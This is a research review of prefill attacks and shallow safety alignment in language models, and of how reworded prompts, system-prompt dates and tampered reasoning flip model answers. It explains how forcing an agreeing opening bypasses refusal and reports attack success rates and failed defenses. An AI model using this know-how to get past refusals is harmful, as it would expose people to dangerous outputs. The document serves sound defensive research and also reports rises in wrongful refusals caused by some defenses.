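Research on harmful requests has concentrated on the first tokens of the reply because a model with safety training usually starts to refuse within its first few words. The most direct way to change them is prefill, an opening that someone else writes for the model to continue. Prefill has ordinary uses, such as keeping replies in a fixed format, but anyone who runs an open model can also use it to begin the reply to a harmful request with words of agreement.

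If $c$ stands for the opening of the reply to a request $x$, the chance of a harmful answer is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(\text{harmful} \mid x, c)$$

Suppose an agreeing opening has a probability of 0.1 percent and leads to a harmful answer 90 percent of the time, while every other opening is safe. The model then gives a harmful answer in 0.09 percent of its replies. Prefill sets the probability of the agreeing opening to 1, which raises the rate of harmful answers to 90 percent. Safety training that only makes such openings rarer does not protect against prefill, because an agreeing opening still leads to a harmful answer 90 percent of the time.

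### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training at the time changed a model mainly over its first few output tokens, a problem they called shallow alignment. Their evidence came from Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which each have a safety-trained version and a base version without that training.

On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama began 96.1 percent of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the requests. Starting its replies with a short refusal reduced that rate to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the wording. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who refuse a request rarely go on to fulfill it.

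Qi and colleagues then took harmful answers written by another model and compared the two Llamas, and the two Gemmas, at each position $k$:

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\;\|\;p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\big]$$

$y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Given the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would. As the researchers prefilled more of these tokens, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

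They blamed the training data. People who write example replies don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from.

The models differ most at the start of a reply, but this is weaker evidence than the prefill tests because other kinds of training also change the start most. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics caused the largest changes at the first two tokens.

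### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed adding training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. They reported that this changed the model's behavior deeper into its replies and often made it more robust.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, later tested this kind of recovery training on five models against six attacks that manipulate the prompt. Recovery training lowered the average attack success rate from 28.4 percent to 11.1 percent, while their own method lowered it to 1.6 percent. Most of the remaining failures with recovery training came from Gemma2-9B, where the rate fell only from 47.5 to 39.6 percent. The rate fell to 9.0 percent on another model and below 3 percent on the other three.

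Recovery training can also make a model refuse too much. Llama3-8B answered 98 percent of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming before the training, and 26 percent after it. None of the six attacks supplies the start of the reply, so the comparison doesn't show how well recovery training works against prefill, the case that motivated it.

### Restoring the harm signal

A model might answer a harmful request after a prefill because it no longer detects that the request is harmful, or because detecting this no longer affects its reply. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested these explanations mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model refused all 100 harmful requests when it wrote its own opening, but 3 percent after a prefill of a few words of agreement. In a sample of the replies that weren't refusals, 94 percent contained coherent harmful content.

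Kwon trained a simple classifier to recognize harmful requests from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmful requests that the model answered after the prefill scored 0.975 on average, and harmless requests scored 0.055. The prefill couldn't have changed these scores, because it comes after the prompt and each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The test does show that the hidden state strongly indicated harm for requests that the model went on to answer.

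That reading still had some influence. With a weaker prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 requests, and the classifier's score predicted which ones with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer.

Kwon then tried to restore refusal during the reply by adding the harm direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the hidden states, at layer 12. Kwon added it over different parts of a window consisting of the prefill and the next 18 generated tokens. This window is far shorter than a full answer.

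| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| First position of the reply only | 9% |
| First half of the window | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window | 41% |
| Whole window, at half strength | 0% |

The first half covers the prefill and about seven generated tokens, while the second half contains no prefill. Comparing them therefore doesn't separate the effect of how early the change comes from the effect of whether it covers the prefill. In a further test, adding the harm direction only to generated tokens restored refusal for at most 3 percent of requests, which suggests that the prefill matters a great deal. Including the early generated tokens strengthened the effect, but only when the change also covered the prefill.

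How often the harm direction reversed a prefill's effect also depended on the prefill's wording. At the same strength, it did so for 86 percent of requests with a very short prefill, but for only 6 to 12 percent with a long and explicit one.

### Random changes of the same size

Adding a large vector in any direction might interrupt the harmful answer, so Kwon repeated the experiment with 24 random directions at right angles to the harm direction, adding a vector of the same length each time. In this comparison, the harm direction restored refusal for 48 percent of requests, and the random directions restored it for 14 percent on average.

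The results behind that average range from 0 to 60 percent. At least one random direction worked better than the harm direction, so a single random control could have landed anywhere in that range. A cruder intervention replaced the hidden state at the start of the reply with the average state from harmful requests. This restored refusal for every request, but so did using the average state from harmless requests. A large enough disruption apparently stops this model from continuing the prefill, and it then defaults to refusing.

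Kwon also compared the model's average hidden states early in the reply when it refused without a prefill and when it had one. The difference between these averages represents the model's own shift from complying to refusing. Adding this difference to the early generated tokens, where the harm direction alone had done almost nothing, raised refusal from about 0 to 74 percent on 100 requests not used to calculate it. A random vector of the same length gave 0 percent refusal. On harmless requests with the same prefill, refusal rose only from 12 to 18 percent, so the change didn't simply make the model refuse everything.

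### Ordinary continuation of text

To find out how the prefill continues to influence the reply, Kwon blocked the early generated tokens from attending to the prefill. The refusal rate rose from 3 to 24 percent. It was 1 percent when Kwon instead removed the same amount of attention from other parts of the prompt, and 4 percent when Kwon blocked only later tokens from attending to the prefill.

The most informative test used the base version of the model, which has no safety training that a prefill could bypass. Blocking attention to the prefill reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64 to 25 percent, while the matched control left it at 64 percent. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the share fell from 68 to 30 percent, compared with 66 percent under the control. Language models' tendency to continue the text in front of them seems to explain most of the effect of prefill,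 without any special weakness in the safety mechanism.

Safety training does affect what the model says once it stops following the prefill. When Kwon blocked attention to the prefill, the share of the freed probability that went to refusal words was about eight times as large in the safety-trained model as in the base model.

The subject of the opening matters as well as its tone. When Kwon started the model's reply to a harmful request with an agreement to write a poem, the model almost never refused, but none of its replies contained harmful instructions.

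These experiments explain only part of the effect, since three quarters of the requests still got no refusal after the blocking. The block also can't affect the first generated token, which the model predicts directly from the last token of the prefill. Larger models refused somewhat more often after the same prefill. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24 percent of requests, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium refused 15 percent. In the safety-trained 7B model, blocking attention did not clearly restore refusals, though it still reduced harmful content.

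### The first token of a reasoning model

Reasoning models can put themselves in a similar position without a prefill, because they tend to begin their reasoning with words such as "Okay" or "Alright" whatever the request. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models with ordinary instruction-following models from the same families. They measured how far the hidden states at token $t$ pointed toward refusal:

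$$S_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} h_{\ell,t} \cdot v_\ell$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $v_\ell$ is a refusal direction for that layer. On harmful requests, the signal in the reasoning models stayed partly in line with that in the ordinary models through the prompt, then fell sharply at the first generated token, while the signal in the ordinary models stayed high. By the paper's normalized measure, the gap between the two kinds of model widened by 189 percent for the 8-billion-parameter pair but only 20 percent for the 7-billion-parameter pair.

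A drop at this position is hard to interpret. Kwon found that the harm reading at the start of a reply depends heavily on the token there, and that an irrelevant opening about a fun fact lowered it more than the attack did. Yang and colleagues used refusal directions instead, but their comparison has a similar problem, because reasoning models tend to start with "Okay" and ordinary models often start a refusal with "I". The reasoning models also used agreeing openings in most of the replies that ended in a refusal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the signal dropped noticeably on harmless requests too.

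Changing the opening provides better evidence. Yang and colleagues made the model begin its reasoning with safety-related words, from the single token "Safety" to an eight-token sentence, and measured the attack success rate on a benchmark of plainly worded harmful requests.

| Start of the reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| One safety token | 20.1% | 4.5% |
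| Three tokens | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Five tokens | 15.7% | 7.4% |
| Eight tokens | 24.6% | 10.5% |
| Refusal direction added at the first token | 15.0% | 7.4% |

One token produced most of the improvement, and longer openings were not consistently better. But the experiment did not include a neutral word or random vector at the same position, so some of the improvement could come from replacing the usual "Okay".

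The researchers also trained a single input vector to replace the reply's opening word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It reduced attack success to 4.8 percent in the 7B model and 2.2 percent in the 8B model. The vector's position mattered, since one trained in the same way but placed before the prompt gave rates of 64.9 and 41.9 percent, higher than with no vector.

The protection also raised wrong refusals on a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, from 13.2 to 37.2 percent in the 7B model and from 5.2 to 11.6 percent in the 8B model. It was weaker against manipulated prompts. On one set of these, attack success in the 8B model fell only from 50.8 to 23.2 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that such prompts prevent the model from recognizing the harm, which changing the start of the reply can't fix.

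### Early in time and early in the text

An ordinary language model generates its reply in order, starting with the first token. A diffusion language model instead begins with a reply made entirely of blanks, predicts every position at once, and fills in some of the blanks at each step. The last word of the reply can therefore be among the first it fills in.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, used this to separate the effects of position and timing. Before the first step, they placed a phrase of agreement at different points in a 128-token reply to a harmful request. The table shows the resulting attack success rates for two safety-trained diffusion models.

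| Position of the phrase | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Start | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| One quarter through | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three quarters through | 29.7% | 5.1% |

A phrase had by far the largest effect at the start in both models. In LLaDA, though, a phrase three quarters of the way through still had a large effect, because the model could use it when filling in everything before it. Refusal phrases had the opposite effect on the base models and were also most effective at the start.

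A second experiment varied the step at which the researchers intervened. If the model ranked "sorry" or "can't" first at some open position at that step, they fixed the word in place there. This reduced harmful answers most in the earliest steps, and in the base models it made little difference after about step 8. The effect may have been weaker later partly because the researchers had fewer chances to intervene, since they changed nothing when neither word ranked first.

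In 98 percent of LLaDA's harmful answers, a word from the researchers' refusal list ranked first at some early position during generation, but the model kept such a word in only 4.1 percent. These words ranked first for about 7 steps on average, compared with 21 in safe answers. The 98 percent figure may overstate real refusals, because the list may include ordinary words. The researchers screened out common words using programming tasks, where words like "really", "important" and "information" would seldom appear, and all three are on the equivalent list for Dream.

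Wang and colleagues used the finding to build a defense that fixes a refusal word in place once the signal has been strong for three consecutive steps. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the defense reduced attack success from 28.8 to 23.3 percent in LLaDA and from 10.0 to 5.3 percent in Dream, with almost no loss of accuracy in mathematics. On another benchmark, attack success in LLaDA rose slightly, from 1.3 to 1.6 percent.

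### Spreading or moving the decision

Other defenses change how the model arrives at a refusal. In several models, removing a single direction from the hidden states can disable refusal. Coalson and Hong's training method finds such a direction, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then repeats the process, each time removing all the directions found so far. After ten rounds, removing all ten directions from Llama3-8B raised its attack success rate only from 0 to 1 percent.

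These redundant internal routes to refusal did not reliably protect models against prefill, in which someone else writes the opening of the reply. With 5 to 25 prefilled tokens, average attack success over five models fell from 49.6 to 21.7 percent. It was 5.5 percent or lower in three of them, but 83.5 to 87.5 percent in Llama3-8B. Against manipulated prompts, Llama3-8B had the lowest average attack success of the five, at 0.5 percent.

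Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, call the opening "the highest-leverage place to intervene" and try to make use of its influence. Their model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a line with its decision to comply or refuse, and only then the reply. Reinforcement learning rewards the right decision or, in another version, a safe reply. After training, the difference between the model and its untrained version extends across the assessment and peaks around the decision, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens.

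Ma and colleagues tested the decision line by overwriting it. When they changed it to a refusal, even the untrained models replied safely in every case. When they changed it to a decision to comply, the untrained models gave many harmful answers but the trained models remained much safer, so training had affected the reply as well as the decision.

The researchers then forced a refusal and prefilled the start of a harmful reply after it. In the untrained models, a handful of prefilled tokens removed most of the protection. Training made Llama-3.1-8B considerably more resistant but helped Qwen3-8B only slightly, and protection declined in every model as the prefill grew longer. The method was designed for attackers who control only the user's messages, and it worked well against them. With the version that rewards the decision, the share of safe replies in multi-turn attacks rose from 59.9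 to 90.4 percent for Llama and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent for Qwen. Wrong refusals of harmless requests also rose on one test, from 10.0 to 20.4 percent for Llama and from 7.2 to 26.4 percent for Qwen.

### Sensitivity or leverage

These results show that the start of a reply can have a large effect on refusal, but not that refusal is sensitive in the sense used for dynamical systems. In a chaotic system, nearly any small disturbance has a large effect, because it soon turns toward the directions that grow fastest. The changes that restored refusal in these experiments had specific content, and random changes of the same length usually had much less effect.

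Coalson and Hong report an attack that manipulates the prompt instead of using a prefill. It almost erased the refusal direction in a Gemma2-9B model that had received recovery training, and it succeeded 82 percent of the time. Restoring that direction during generation reduced the success rate to 0 percent, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80 percent.

Such a gap doesn't require any growth of small differences. For a small change $\delta$ to a hidden state, the change in the probability of refusal is approximately

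$$\Delta R \approx g \cdot \delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which points in the direction that raises refusal fastest. A change along $g$ has an effect of $|g||\delta|$, while a random change of the same length mostly misses that direction and typically has only about 1/39 of the effect in a model the size of Kwon's. A completely stable system would show the same gap. The actual changes were too large for this approximation to be exact, and Kwon's half-strength result suggests a threshold. Still, "leverage" describes these findings better than "sensitivity": the right content at the right position has a large effect, while most other changes of that size have little.

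Resampling can miss this kind of influence. In the last layer of a reasoning model studied by Yang and colleagues, "Okay" had a probability of 55 percent as the first token and "Alright" 45 percent, with practically nothing left for any other word. A search for forking tokens would compare only these two, and they probably lead to much the same replies. The entropy at this position is high, but the model almost never writes the word that would change the reply. Similarly, when Ma and colleagues sampled 1,248 decisions per model at various temperatures, their trained models practically never switched from refusing to complying.

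None of this rules out sensitivity in the stricter sense, because the experiments used changes large enough to alter the outcome and did not track how a tiny difference at the first token grows. The best candidate for a counterexample comes from Wang, Dravid and colleagues, who tested several short openings on the base model Olmo-3-7B. Two of the openings used the same common word and differed only in the punctuation and spacing around it. The share of replies to unsafe requests that were harmful was 0.2 percent with one and 42.4 percent with the other.

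The two versions are different tokens that may have appeared in different kinds of document, although the effect looks to a user like extreme sensitivity to a trivial edit. The researchers showed that such associations can be created on purpose by replacing the usual opening word of reasoning traces with "chicken" throughout a set of training data and retraining the model. Starting a reply with "Chicken" then raised accuracy on MATH-500 to 37.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the original data.

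They did not repeat this experiment for refusal. Both versions of the opening also moved the hidden states toward those of reasoning traces, so this measure doesn't explain why only one of them led to harmful answers. In mathematics, inserting the original word at the start of the first or second paragraph nearly doubled the base model's accuracy, while inserting it in the third to sixth lowered it.

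The researchers selected the two openings, along with a few others, so the difference between them can't show how much an average change in punctuation matters. Testing many random variations of spacing and punctuation could provide an estimate. If nearly all of them left the refusal rate unchanged, the large difference between these two openings would be another case of leverage, produced by a form that happens to carry a strong association. If many of them shifted the rate by tens of percentage points, the start of the reply would be sensitive even to changes that nobody chose for their effect.

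## Whether sensitivity predicts failures under reworded questions and injected text

Most people who change a model's prompt do so without meaning to make it fail, as when they swap a name, write "5 dollars" instead of "$5", or ask the same question a day later. If sensitive positions explain the resulting failures, such changes should flip answers mainly where the model's reasoning already branches easily. So far, researchers have mostly counted how often answers flip without identifying where the reasoning branches.

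### Changed names and number formats

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K. They replaced the names in 341 problems and rewrote the numbers in 336, for example turning "60%" into "60 percent". Three models answered both versions with greedy decoding. A pair counted as a flip if a model solved the original but not the new version.

| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | All pairs |
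|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These are shares of all pairs, including those where the model got the original wrong, so the share of correct answers lost is higher. Qwen2.5-7B solved at most 60.4 percent of the problems with rewritten numbers, which is surprisingly low for such a trivial edit. Scoring may explain part of this, since a model that reads "5 dollars" might answer "18 dollars" where the scoring program expects "18".

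The definition also ignores answers that changed from wrong to right, so a flip rate isn't the same as the loss of accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes separately.

Other tests suggest smaller effects, especially in larger models. Paraphrasing the 30 AIME 2026 problems lowered the score of K2-Horizon-375B by 3.3 points, a net loss of one problem, and that of K2-Horizon-7B by 10 points, a net loss of three, according to *Magenta* (2026). *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 kinds of change to mathematics problems and found average losses of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open models lost much more, but mainly when the change scrambled the text or its layout. Substituting words had fairly little effect on any of the models.

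### The amplification index

Han and colleagues also tested whether differences inside the network predict a flip. Like Du and colleagues, they applied the model's final scoring step at every layer. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence $\Delta_\ell$ between the resulting token probabilities for the two versions of a problem at layer $\ell$. If $\ell_0$ is the first layer at which the two versions have different leading tokens and $L$ is the last layer, their Cascading Amplification Index is

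$$\mathrm{CAI} = \frac{1}{L-\ell_0}\sum_{\ell=\ell_0}^{L-1} \mathbf{1}[\Delta_{\ell+1} > \Delta_\ell]$$

The index is the share of the remaining layers at which the difference grew, regardless of how much it grew. Successive differences of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.02 give an index of 0.75, although the last difference is a fifth of the first. Differences of 0.10, 0.09, 0.08, 0.07 and 0.60 give 0.25, although the difference grew sixfold overall.

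| Model | Mean index, flipped pairs | Mean index, other pairs | AUC of the index | AUC of the first divergent layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.616 | 0.545 | 0.679 | 0.579 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.548 | 0.511 | 0.593 | 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.500 | 0.472 | 0.560 | 0.605 |

The index predicted flips better than the first divergent layer in two of the three models. Both are weak predictors compared with guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5. In Qwen's flipped pairs, the difference grew at only half of the layers on average, which is hard to call amplification. Han and colleagues measured the index only at the answer token, so it doesn't show where in the reasoning two runs split.

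They also took 60 flipped problems per model and copied hidden states from the original problem into the run on the reworded one, at the tokens that differed. Copying at some layer restored the correct answer for 43 of the 60 problems in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They conclude that failures pass through a narrow bottleneck in Llama and spread out in the other two models. The Qwen result is puzzling because copying the states of every changed token at an early enough layer should nearly restore the original question. New number formats often change the number of tokens, so the tokens in the two versions may not have lined up.

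### Rewordings that change the meaning

A rewording may also change the question's meaning. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, looked for such cases by finding paraphrases that most models got wrong even though they got the original right. In their own data, 7 of the 15 paraphrases they audited from one category were incorrect. In MathCheck, a published benchmark, they found 4 faulty paraphrases in 129 groups. Removing those four moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

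With their corrected data, they compared nine models on the 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in the original wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict under at least one equivalent rewording for 41.9 percent of these theorems, compared with 4.7 percent for DeepSeek V3. Each theorem had about six rewordings, so if failures were independent, a failure rate of about 9 percent per rewording would be enough to produce the 41.9 percent figure.

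Failures clustered on certain theorems more than expected by chance in most of the models tested. We would expect this if some questions leave a model close to a different answer. But every theorem in the set was true, so a rewording that merely made a model more inclined to say "false" would also count as a failure.

### Single words in the prompt

In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, blocking one prompt word corrected more of Qwen-3.5-4B's answers than it made wrong. The experiment also shows how much the choice of word matters.

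To choose the word, Jiang and colleagues deleted each prompt word in turn and recalculated the probability of the response the model had already written. The influence of word $k$ is

$$\Delta_k = |L_{\setminus k} - L|$$

where $L$ is the average log-probability per token with the full prompt and $L_{\setminus k}$ is the same average without the word. They also had the model label words as relevant or irrelevant to its response. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after blocking different words.

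| Blocked word | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| Most influential word | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| Random candidate word | 73.5% | 84.2% |
| Most influential word labeled irrelevant | 81.2% | 87.8% |
| Another word labeled irrelevant, at random | 75.6% | 87.0% |
| Least influential word labeled irrelevant | 74.5% | 86.1% |

The measure clearly identifies words whose removal hurts accuracy. However, the most influential word is often a number in the problem, and it is obvious without any measurement that removing it will make a model fail. Comparing irrelevant words is more useful because it partly controls for content. In Qwen, blocking the most influential of these words changed accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with 2.2 points for the least influential. In Gemma, the differences are too small to conclude much from.

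Some of the blocked words, such as "concise" and "short", came from the instructions and not from the problems, so part of the benefit may come from weakening an instruction about the form of the answer.

Deleting a word with little meaning can change which word a model writes next. In one example, Qwen was about to write "complete", which had a probability of 14.4 percent, ahead of "significant" at 12.1 percent. Deleting the word "and" 17 words earlier lowered "complete" to 8.5 percent and left "significant" unchanged, so "significant" became the more likely word. The original margin was small, as in the rounding experiments.

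### The date in the system prompt

Software often inserts the current date into the hidden instructions that a chat model reads before the user's message. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) changed only this date, using tasks whose answers do not depend on it. The study tested six models on 96 items from each of four benchmarks, with nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Repeating a run with the same date reproduced every response exactly, so any difference between dates came from changing the date.

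Changing the date switched a median of 6.6 percent of items between right and wrong, but accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by one day switched 4.3 percent of items, and changing the batch size from 32 to 8, which affects only rounding, switched 4.2 percent. The similarity suggests that the number of switches depends more on how many close calls a model's responses contain than on what disturbs them. The evidence would be stronger if the same items switched in both cases.

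How often the text changes is a poor guide to how often the result does:

| Model | Answers with different text | Items that switched between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 38% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% | 8.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68% | 15.9% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 69% | 5.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81% | 9.5% |

Four models changed their text almost equally often, but SmolLM3 switched between right and wrong more than twice as often as Granite.

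Zahran and colleagues also selected dates for their large effect on the model's output probabilities. For Mistral, these dates shifted the probabilities up to 7.6 times as much as the strongest of 16 random dates, without a significant loss of accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, one selected date lowered accuracy on exam questions by 36.5 points. The dates that caused large losses in the Llama models were all far outside 2024–2026, and they did so mostly by triggering refusals. Whether a model failed therefore did not depend simply on how much its probabilities shifted.

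### A bound on the effect of a disturbance

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, tried to derive how far a disturbance can move an answer. Their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, treats reasoning as a repeated calculation. At each step, a function $f$ takes the current hidden state $h$ and the question $x$, both vectors, and produces the next hidden state. The main assumption is that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there are fixed limits on how much it can enlarge a difference:

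$$|f(h_1,x_1)-f(h_2,x_2)| \le \gamma\,|h_1-h_2| + C\,|x_1-x_2|$$

If a disturbance $\delta$ changes the question, the difference $\varepsilon_k$ between the two hidden states after step $k$ satisfies

$$|\varepsilon_k| \le \gamma\,|\varepsilon_{k-1}| + C\,|\delta|$$

The first term carries over the difference from the previous step. The second adds a new contribution because the model reads the altered question again at every step. Applying the rule over $K$ steps gives the paper's bound:

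$$|\varepsilon_K| \le \left(A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}(1-\gamma^K)\right)|\delta|$$

where $A$ is the largest ratio of $|\varepsilon_1|$ to $|\delta|$. The researchers also assume that $\gamma$ is below 1, so that old differences fade. They conclude that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of a disturbance but that even infinitely many can't remove it.

Neither conclusion follows from the bound. Both runs start from the same hidden state, so they can differ by at most $C|\delta|$ after one step, and $A$ can't exceed $C$. The bound therefore rises with the number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $A = C = 1$, it is 1.5 times the disturbance when $K$ is 1, 1.75 times when $K$ is 2, and approaches 2 times as $K$ grows. This is only an upper limit, so the actual difference could still fall to zero.

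Wang and colleagues found in experiments that answers varied less when models used more steps, up to a point. The effect may be real, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

The assumption of Lipschitz continuity also fails once the model has to choose a token. Suppose the vectors of two competing tokens are a distance of 1 apart, and two inputs that differ by only 0.000001 fall on opposite sides of a tie between the tokens. Greedy decoding then selects a different token for each input, and the difference grows a millionfold. Inputs closer to the tie give an even larger ratio, so no finite $C$ and $\gamma$ cover every case. The paper extends the theorem to questions with several tokens by joining their vectors into one, but this doesn't address the choice of new tokens during the response.

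The assumption can hold while no token changes, but then the final answer doesn't change either. Replacing tokens with averages would remove the jumps but wouldn't guarantee that $\gamma$ is below 1. Jones found chaos in a loop that uses such averages, which would be impossible if every difference in the hidden state shrank at each step.

To support the assumption about $\gamma$, Wang and colleagues treated the bound as an exact equation and fitted it to measured differences, obtaining values between 0.014 and 0.896. But a fit describes typical cases, so it doesn't show that the bound holds in the worst case, as a bound must. The fitted value for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.476 on MATH problems and 0.014 on GPQA questions, although under the theory $\gamma$ is fixed for a given model.

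They also gave each model 11 to 29 versions of its instructions and compared the spread of the input vectors with the variety of its answers. The correlation was 0.62 across all models and datasets. Most spreads were small, but even among these the variety of answers differed widely. Near-ties in probability between candidate tokens would produce that pattern.

### Tampered reasoning and counterarguments

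Inserted text can supply a wrong answer directly. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 solve arithmetic problems, changed digits in its written results, and gave the altered reasoning to several models as their own earlier work. In one multiplication, they changed a single digit of the product. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the problem again and reached the correct final addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082, but gave the altered result, 159,973,389,714,262, instead of the correct sum, 159,973,388,714,262.

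Cui and colleagues scored how far a model adopted the changed digits, from 0.5 for full resistance to 1 for full adoption. For addition problems, the average score was 0.875 when they altered only the results. It fell to 0.75 when they also inserted irrelevant reasoning or deleted the passages that verified the result, and to 0.5 when they deleted the self-reflection passages. They conclude that changes to the final tokens matter more than changes to the structure of the reasoning.

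There is little evidence for this. The arithmetic tests used four models, and the averages match what would result if three of them, then two, and then none adopted a single altered digit. Every version also contained an altered result, so the experiment shows that structural changes weakened the effect of a wrong result, but not how they would affect reasoning with a correct one. The researchers also didn't alter a number in the middle of a calculation, so they can't separate the effect of a number's position at the end from the effect of its being the answer.

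Models generally detected the tampering more often when more digits had changed. A larger disturbance can therefore do less harm if it is easier to detect. Similarly, reasoning models usually recovered from an unrelated paragraph in their own traces.

The subject of a question also affects how easily inserted text changes the answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' answers with counterarguments and found that the share of changed answers varied by more than 60 percentage points across subjects. Nine of the ten most stable subjects were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that attack success also varies with where in the prompt the text is inserted.

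### A direct test

None of these experiments first locates sensitive positions and then checks whether insertions there cause more failures. A test of this would have four steps:

1. Resample a response from many positions to measure how strongly the choice of text at each one affects the outcome distribution.
2. Select positions with high and low sensitivity, and record a predicted flip rate for each before inserting anything.
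3. At every selected position, generate continuations without a change, after a harmless sentence, and after random words with the same number of tokens.
4. Compare the predictions with those of a method that knows only the content of the question, the surrounding text and the insertion.

The first step needs two separate sets of continuations, because some of the positions that look most sensitive will look that way by chance. If 50 positions had no effect and two answers were equally likely, the highest measured total variation distance would still be about 0.18 with 100 continuations for each of the two prefixes compared at a position. Measuring the selected positions again with new continuations would remove this bias.

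High- and low-sensitivity positions should also be equally far into the response and in similar kinds of sentences. Otherwise, any difference between them could simply reflect that early changes or changes to plans matter more. The unchanged continuations show how often the answer would have differed anyway.

Inserting random words helps separate sensitivity from leverage. If random words flip more answers at the positions that resampling marked as sensitive than elsewhere, those positions amplify disturbances regardless of content. If only meaningful sentences flip more answers there, the content matters as well as the position. Reliably detecting a difference between flip rates of 10 and 15 percent would take about 700 independent insertions in each group.

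The comparison with content is essential because content alone may predict many failures. Both the subject of the question and the type of word could be informative. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) measured which types of token changed most in probability under two added prompts with opposite meanings. The lists for the two prompts contained 64 and 66 types, and 61 appeared on both. A simple list of sensitive words might therefore predict some of the same failures as a sensitivity map that takes a lot of compute to produce.

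Reworded questions need a different version of the test, because resampling finds forks in the model's own text and a rewording changes the prompt. Researchers could use the number and size of the forks in the original response to predict which questions will get a different answer when reworded. They would have to compare questions that the model solves equally often, because a model that solves a question half the time will often give different answers to it without any rewording.

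As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full test. The closest study is *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which examined how the first word of a reasoning trace affects its length. The researchers replaced that word in traces from three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, kept the text after it fixed, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed at each later position. The 10 percent of positions that changed most accounted for 69 to 82 percent of the total change.

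Liu and colleagues then blocked attention to the first word at the most affected positions. This reduced the difference in length between traces beginning with "Okay" and "First" by 51 to 96 percent. Blocking it at every third position reduced the difference less, even though it was blocked at more positions. A map of sensitive positions can therefore predict where an intervention works. But they selected positions where the first word mattered and then removed its influence there, so some success was almost guaranteed. The most affected positions were also more common early in the trace, and blocking every third position does not control for that.

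In the same study, replacing a first word such as "Okay" with "To" while keeping the next 199 tokens fixed shortened the rest of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on GSM8K from an average of 1,461 tokens to 419. Accuracy fell only from 88.6 to 86.3 percent. A map could therefore accurately show which positions control length but still be little help in predicting wrong answers.
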